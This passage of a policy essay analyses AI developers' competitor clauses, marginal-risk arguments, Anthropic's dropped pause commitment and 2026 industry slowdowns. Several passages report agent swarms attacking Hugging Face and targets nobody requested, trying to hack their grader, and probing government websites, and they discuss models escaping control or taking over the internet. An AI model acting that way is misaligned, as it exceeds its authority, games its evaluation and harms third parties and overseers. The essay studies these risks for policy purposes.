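It is unclear how the appendix applies here. The first rule covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop" as well as one it already has, so expecting to develop such a model could be enough to trigger it. But Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor was close. If one was, the second rule would apply only with evidence that every such competitor had strong safeguards. Without that evidence, neither rule would apply. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications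 of meeting the threshold. Zinner, writing two days later, found no separate announcement.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI added its competitor clause to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, on four conditions:

1. It must first rigorously confirm that the risks in the world have really changed.
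2. It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
3. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than those of the other developer.

OpenAI's policy requires it to keep its safeguards unless a rival's release allows it to lower them. Anthropic's policy imposes no general duty to delay, but the company must delay if its rivals are far behind or demonstrably careful. In the three-way race with a careless C, a developer following OpenAI's rules could lower its safeguards only after C had released its model, and only to a level above C's. A developer following Anthropic's rules would have no fixed level to lower. OpenAI's text is stricter on this point, although OpenAI alone decides what counts as comparable or meaningful. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, it interpreted its own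 framework more leniently than outside critics did.

Google DeepMind's wording is looser than OpenAI's and attaches no similar conditions. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company said that some safeguards have much less value to society if only some developers adopt them, and that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta built the comparison with rivals into its definition of risk. In its framework of the same month, it reserved its highest risk category for models that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic plan. On a natural reading, a model that offers no more help than a rival's existing model does not uniquely enable anything, so Meta could relax its restrictions because of a rival's model without invoking an exception.

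These texts may be out of date. InfoQ, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI published a new framework on 18 November 2026 for managing frontier models throughout their life cycle. The framework may have changed the clause.

No developer is publicly known to have lowered a safeguard under any of these clauses. OpenAI would have to announce it if it did. Anthropic seems to have had little need to cite rivals' conduct so far, at least for automated research, because it judged the catastrophic risk from its July models to be low in itself, and METR agreed. If Google or Meta relied on its clause, outsiders would find it much harder to tell, because the decision would look like an ordinary judgement about risk.

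### Marginal risk, worked through

All these clauses rest on *marginal risk*, the risk that one developer adds when its rivals carry on regardless. If C already offers a model that will help anyone make a weapon, a terrorist whom A turns away can go to C. A's safeguards then slow its work and drive away customers while protecting few people. This is another example of displacement, and the reasoning can be correct for a single developer.

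This reasoning becomes a problem when several developers use it. In this invented example, the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack depends on how many of the three developers have weak safeguards.

| Developers with weak safeguards | Chance of catastrophe | Increase from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | |
| One | 8% | 7 points |
| Two | 10% | 2 points |
| Three | 11% | 1 point |

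The first developer with weak safeguards adds most of the risk because an attacker needs only one helpful model. If each of three developers expects the other two to have weak safeguards, each calculates that weakening its own would raise the risk from 10 to 11 percent, and each can truthfully report that it is adding one percentage point. If all three act on this calculation, the risk is 11 percent instead of 1. Together they have added ten points, but their separate calculations account for only three.

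The argument cannot honestly justify going first, since the first developer to weaken its safeguards adds seven points. But a developer may weaken its safeguards just because it expects the others to, and if all of them expect this, all of them will do it. Two developers ended up racing in the assurance game for the same reason. OpenAI's clause guards against this better than Anthropic's 2024 footnote did, because OpenAI has to confirm an actual release, whereas Anthropic could have acted when a rival was only about to cross a threshold.

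The argument is also weaker for some dangers than for others. An attacker who can already use C's model gains little from A's, but each developer's model adds a separate risk of escaping its developer's control. Suppose that each model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster this way with strong safeguards and a 4 percent chance with weak ones, independently of the others. If A switches from strong to weak safeguards, the total risk rises from about 3.0 to 5.9 percent when B and C have strong safeguards, and from about 8.8 to 11.5 percent when they have weak ones. The increase is 2.9 percentage points in the first case and 2.8 in the second, so A adds almost as much risk when its rivals' safeguards are weak as when they are strong. An honest calculation under OpenAI's third condition should therefore rule out most adjustments to safeguards against this danger.

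Anthropic's stronger argument is that a careful company does good by staying at the frontier. It can publish safety methods that others copy and show governments what is possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. Those companies, he writes, almost always took more interest in the practice afterward.

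The same invented numbers can be used to test this argument. If A pauses and presents no risk, while B and C remain careless at 4 percent each, the total risk is about 7.8 percent. Suppose instead that A stays in the race and its example cuts the risk from B and C to 3 percent each. If A keeps strong safeguards, the total is about 6.9 percent, which is lower than if it had paused. If A weakens its safeguards to keep up, the total is about 9.7 percent, which is higher than if it had paused. A company's good influence on its rivals can therefore be a reason to keep competing, but a company with weak safeguards would need a great deal of influence to justify it. In this example, A would have to cut each rival's risk from 4 percent to 2 just to make up for its own weak safeguards.

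Both arguments also assume that rivals would advance just as fast without the company. This is doubtful for a leader, because followers copy it and, as in Gan's model, slow down when it stops. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A leading developer that treats its rivals' speed as fixed underestimates its own contribution to the risk. The chemical industry gives another reason for doubt, since Chinese producers seem to have replaced only a fraction of the PFOS that 3M stopped making.

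### Was a promise broken?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of both bad faith and bad policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that the February 2026 rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Some of those people presumably work at Anthropic, since Amodei says many recruits joined because the company was known for doing something responsible.

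On the day Anthropic released the new version, Holden Karnofsky defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to its commitments.

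The 2024 footnote supports Karnofsky and gave careful readers of that version fair warning. Readers of the 2023 version had much less warning, because its exception covered a reckless rogue state, not a competitor with ordinary commercial motives. Anthropic followed its procedure for changing the policy, so it probably did not breach the text. But it had publicly said it would stop if it could not make its models safe enough, and it withdrew that commitment as the harder thresholds approached. Rivals, employees and governments have little reason to rely on a commitment that the company can cancel before keeping it becomes difficult. The pause commitment is also poor evidence of how Anthropic would behave under pressure, since it is not known to have ever forced the company to stop.

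Other developers may copy Anthropic's retreat. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. If its example helped raise standards in 2023, its retreat may help lower them. The order of events makes it hard to assign blame, however. Anthropic's October 2024 footnote came before the clauses at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but those companies had their own reasons to want such clauses. Both had adopted them by April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

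Risk could also rise gradually if companies call every increase small. The developer that wants to release a model also decides whether the added risk is meaningful, and it compares it with the risk at the time. In the example of A, B and C, suppose that A and B both have a clause like OpenAI's. C weakens its safeguards in four stages, and A and B follow each time, staying slightly more careful than C. Each of their adjustments adds 0.8 percentage points to the total risk, which either company could call negligible. After eight adjustments, A and B have together added 6.4 points, on top of whatever C added, without breaking a condition. The fourth condition requires them to be more careful than C, but it also lets the least careful company in the industry determine how careful the others must be. They could avoid much of this increase by measuring every change against the risk on a fixed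 date.

Anthropic's main reply is that the old policy had become unrealistic. It could have kept the pause commitment on paper and defined the remaining levels so loosely that it would always pass, but it says this would have undermined the policy's purpose and that it preferred to admit what it could not do alone. This is a good answer to anyone who would have been satisfied with the old wording. It is a less convincing reason for leaving the gap in Appendix A, because Anthropic could have admitted its limits and still promised, for example, never to release a model above some level of absolute risk.

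Anthropic can also point out that it still promises to maintain or improve its existing level 3 protections whatever its rivals do. This part of its restraint is therefore still unilateral, but the company had already built these protections and found them affordable. Like Nixon and Bush, Anthropic has been most willing to bind itself unconditionally where it gives up the least.

Anthropic's new policy also promises more disclosure than the old one. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months and has promised to say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model's contribution looks small next to that of rivals. It must obtain an outside review if a report covers highly capable models and omits information readers need to judge the risk. These rules could make misuse of the marginal-risk argument easier to detect than it was under the old policy.

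The first serious test of this openness had a mixed result. METR received extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and a company worried about a race should not share ways to speed it up. But B and C can follow a rule like Anthropic's second one only if they have strong evidence that A is safe, and A has a reason to withhold that evidence if it fears helping them.

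## AI developers slow down or refuse business in 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a rival does. Yet in 2026 several AI developers gave up customers, revenue, capability or time when the law did not require it. California and the European Union now require large developers to manage their risks, but neither requires them to refuse a contract or delay training a model.

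### A contract, a product and a skill

Early in 2026 the US Defense Department pressed its AI suppliers to permit every lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. At the end of February President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million. The declaration put much more business at risk, because other military contractors might have had to stop using its models too.

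Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If those limits are as firm as Anthropic's, the department gained little by changing suppliers, but if they are weaker, Anthropic's refusal mainly moved the work to a rival. Anthropic sued in March and won a temporary order from a federal judge in California, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation made under a different law. Unlike Anthropic, the pulp mills and chemical companies did not risk government punishment for being stricter than the law required.

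In April Anthropic also declined to put a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave selected technology firms and maintainers of important software access to the model, and offered them up to $100 million in free use, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. A week later OpenAI released a cybersecurity model to vetted defenders only. By November Anthropic had two products, which according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic thus gave up some sales for a while and then found a way to recover most of them.

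The Chinese developer Moonshot limited the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. That is still far above the previous model's 33 percent. Because Moonshot publishes its models' weights, anyone who downloads them can strip out a filter that refuses dangerous requests. Knowledge that the model never learned is harder to add, although someone with the right data could train it in.

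### The calls to slow down

A broader effort began in the summer, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI halted development of its models in July. By the end of the month more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed a statement, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). In it they asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The policy analysts Fist and Khan later counted more than 1,300 signatories, from every American frontier developer.

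In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Amodei went further and wrote that companies had to improve their models' abilities more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown that a swarm of agents could pursue a goal fanatically, attack targets nobody had asked it to attack, and try to hack the program that graded its work. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

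Amodei did not think earlier calls for a pause had made sense. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for longer would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Current models offer far more to study. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

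The plan has three steps. Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require it of everyone else. It made the other two steps, which are harder, conditional on what others did.

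Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the general direction within hours. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared the companies to act without waiting for a law. The challenge was fair because the law already allowed each company to slow down.

OpenAI stopped training its latest models on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI expected to have to pause again. That week Trump had agreed with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

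### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei disclosed in the second part of his essay that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He said no incident had prompted the delay and the company wanted to better protect the model's weights and better align the model with what people intend. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

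The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that they come from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, the teams that advance capabilities. Anthropic says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company is also replacing some outside software with its own code to make its weights harder to steal. Models already on sale are unaffected.

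Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, since American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, after the company had raised $81 billion in a record stock-market listing on 19 November. The rise gives no sign that the delay cost shareholders much, though one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

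Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after it has a new frontier model before using that model to improve future ones. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei had already said that Anthropic may lengthen its wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

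The effect depends on how fast AI can build AI. Suppose little progress happens until a new model is allowed to help, and the model then takes a certain number of days to build its successor. The table gives the total time between generations, using invented figures for those days of work.

| Days of work per generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 days | 134 days | 180 to 210 days |
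| 20 | 20 days | 34 days | 80 to 110 days |
| 1 | 1 day | 15 days | 61 to 91 days |

If each generation takes four months, a 14-day wait slows development by about 12 percent. If each generation takes a day, the same wait cuts the number of generations in a year from 365 to 24, and the longer wait cuts it to between four and six. Anthropic's 14-day wait therefore has little effect on the company now and would matter most in a runaway acceleration, when 24 generations a year might still be far too many. The calculation also overstates how much both waits slow development, because older models can keep working on the successor in the meantime.

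The AI researcher Jeremy Howard had suggested a stricter rule in June, which Willison (2026) quotes. The company with the top-ranked model would agree never to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard thought the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, but a rival with access to the best model could use it to build a better one, so the rule would not reliably slow progress. It would spread power among more companies, which was Howard's real aim, since he opposes slowing self-improvement.

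### How to measure a shared limit

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving, industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. Under their proposal, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the limits as something for the laboratories to agree on. Amodei asks for legislation that would let the government block a model that reached a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

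Both proposals need a way to tell when a model has reached a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. It is *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Take a passage of N words and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the model gave to each word that actually came next. Then

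perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If a model gives the four words of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, and one that predicted every word with certainty would score 1. (Real models predict fragments of words, so a fair comparison between companies has to correct for how each divides up the text.)

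Perplexity has advantages as a shared measure. It is a single number that developers already calculate, and it tends to improve smoothly as models grow, whereas a model's score on a test of a particular skill can jump suddenly. A limit on perplexity could also take effect during pretraining, before anyone has turned the model into an agent.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. In *reinforcement learning*, which usually follows pretraining, a developer rewards a model for completing tasks. This can make the model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at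 predicting ordinary text.

Suppose the industry agreed that no model's perplexity on a chosen collection of text could fall below 4. A company at 4.1 could stop pretraining, use the computing power it saved for reinforcement learning, and produce a far more capable agent that still scored 4.1. This would comply with the agreement but defeat its purpose. Kaplan's objection seems right for a limit based on perplexity alone. Perplexity could still be useful alongside tests of what a model can do, and if two rivals publish the same measurement, each learns something new about the other.

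### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm that it delayed anything. Unlike a nuclear test or satellite debris, a pause in training leaves no visible trace, and the November start was an internal plan. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the company might have finished pretraining some models and be using the time and computing power for later stages of their development, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement an employee would expose a fake pause. Anthropic is also now a listed company, and American securities law penalises false statements that matter to investors. These are reasons to believe that the delay is real, but they do not show how much work it held back.

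Embedded evaluators could do better, because with an employee's access they could look at training schedules, computing use and staff assignments, and question the people involved. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes station inside banks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported Anthropic's promise in September, and by the end of November the company had begun working with such evaluators. According to Amodei, a White House accord on superintelligence has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

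The arrangement still depends on the company's consent, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's October report showed. A law could give evaluators a right of entry that companies could not withdraw. Amodei asks for such a right, along with mandatory risk assessments when a developer starts work on a model or uses it internally, and audits that include simulated attempts to steal the model's weights.

### Whether rivals have followed

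OpenAI comes closest to having matched Anthropic's six-week delay. Deutscher reports that Altman and Brockman said OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model, but they seem to have given no start date or length. OpenAI's halts in July and September followed incidents that would have made it hard to carry on as usual. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced comparable delays, though Musk and Hassabis endorsed the direction of an essay, which required no sacrifice from them.

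In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed its first release of Claude by roughly six months. That delay was about four times as long as the present one. Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, did not wait. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

The new delay became public only days before this was written, so it does not yet show whether Anthropic's restraint will persist. The first test comes in January, when the company must decide whether its security and alignment are good enough. Anthropic could easily abandon a six-week delay quietly or make up the time later. Postponing again while a rival released a better model would be much stronger evidence of lasting restraint.

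Competition law makes it harder for AI developers to slow down together. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two developers agreed to delay their next models by three months, a court might treat this as an agreement to limit output, because customers would wait longer for better products. A good motive might not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because price competition would endanger public safety.

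Each company can still delay on its own, publish its reasons and share safety research. Offering to delay if another company does is legally riskier, although an assurance game calls for that kind of exchange. Amodei wrote in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. A law that imposed the same wait on everyone would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule, not making a deal. OpenAI's idea that laboratories agree on limits among themselves would need legal protection more than Amodei's proposed legislation would.

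This answers part of Sacks's challenge. According to The AI Daily Brief, critics of the July statement had also complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. Each company can stop its own work, but the companies cannot safely sign an agreement to stop together. But the law does not explain why Anthropic waits 14 days when it thinks everyone should wait at least 60.

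### The lead over China

Amodei says that American frontier developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. The extra year or two that he hoped for in September would use up all of it if American developers slowed down and Chinese ones did not. A delay that long therefore requires either Chinese participation or some way to keep Chinese developers behind.

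Amodei favours both safety talks with China and continued controls on the export of advanced chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills that Amodei supports to tighten those controls, and agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The talks and the controls may conflict, because China has less reason to accept a joint slowdown while the United States is trying to limit its access to chips. But a government that is behind also gains more from a shared limit if the alternative is to fall further behind.

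An American-only pause would not erase the whole lead at once if followers also slowed down, as they do in Gan's model. One of StanislavKrym's readers suggests that American companies have recently made it harder for Chinese companies to train models on their outputs, and so worry less that Chinese companies will catch up. If so, keeping methods secret may allow a longer delay.

A report described by Fudan University in Shanghai also suggested that one laboratory stopping alone would achieve little. It therefore proposed a pause that would begin only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions, with effective verification. The United States and China are far from such an arrangement. In September they agreed to cooperate, including through a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but does not limit what either country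 builds.

### The sceptics

Some critics suspect that the companies want to use regulation against their competitors. Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slower one. The company had just had two profitable quarters, was preparing to sell shares, and estimated its potential market at more than $30 trillion. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would benefit the leader, and Karpf does not think the industry should police itself.

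A bill that leaked from Anthropic in October gave some support to the suspicion of regulatory capture. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that it was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state regulation. In November, Amodei wrote instead that federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both state regulation and liability. The November proposals fit that suspicion poorly, because a company that wanted only to protect itself would be unlikely to ask to remain liable after following every rule. The terms Anthropic accepts in an actual bill will be better evidence than either document.

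The suspicion that all this is publicity is harder to dismiss, because a company that sells to cautious customers and recruits idealistic engineers benefits from looking responsible. Amodei's account of a "race to the top" depends on such benefits. But a company can show real restraint because it wants a good reputation, as the pulp mills did. Moving 100 engineers off capabilities work is a large sacrifice to make for favourable coverage, if the company actually does it and does not soon move them back.

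Mowshowitz's main complaint is that Anthropic is doing too little. He grants that it sometimes makes substantial sacrifices to do the right thing, but he considers even its best practices woefully inadequate for superintelligence. He argues that by staying at the front, it pushes its rivals to develop AI faster as well as more safely. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and the benefits are great, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

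RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, defends that position with rough numbers. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic develops the most powerful AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance when someone else does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

The defence assumes that Anthropic's presence does not make the race more dangerous. Suppose instead that it speeds everyone up and lowers the chance of a good outcome by ten points, to 70 percent if Anthropic gets there first and 50 percent if another developer does. Let s be the probability that Anthropic gets there first. The chance of a good outcome is then 50 + 20s percent if it stays in, compared with 60 percent if it drops out. Staying is better only if s is above one half, and few companies in a race this close could be confident of that. Slowing down while remaining in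 the race can reduce the ten-point penalty, but it may also reduce s. Whether slowing down for six weeks improves the odds depends on which effect is larger. That depends largely on what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developers do in that time.
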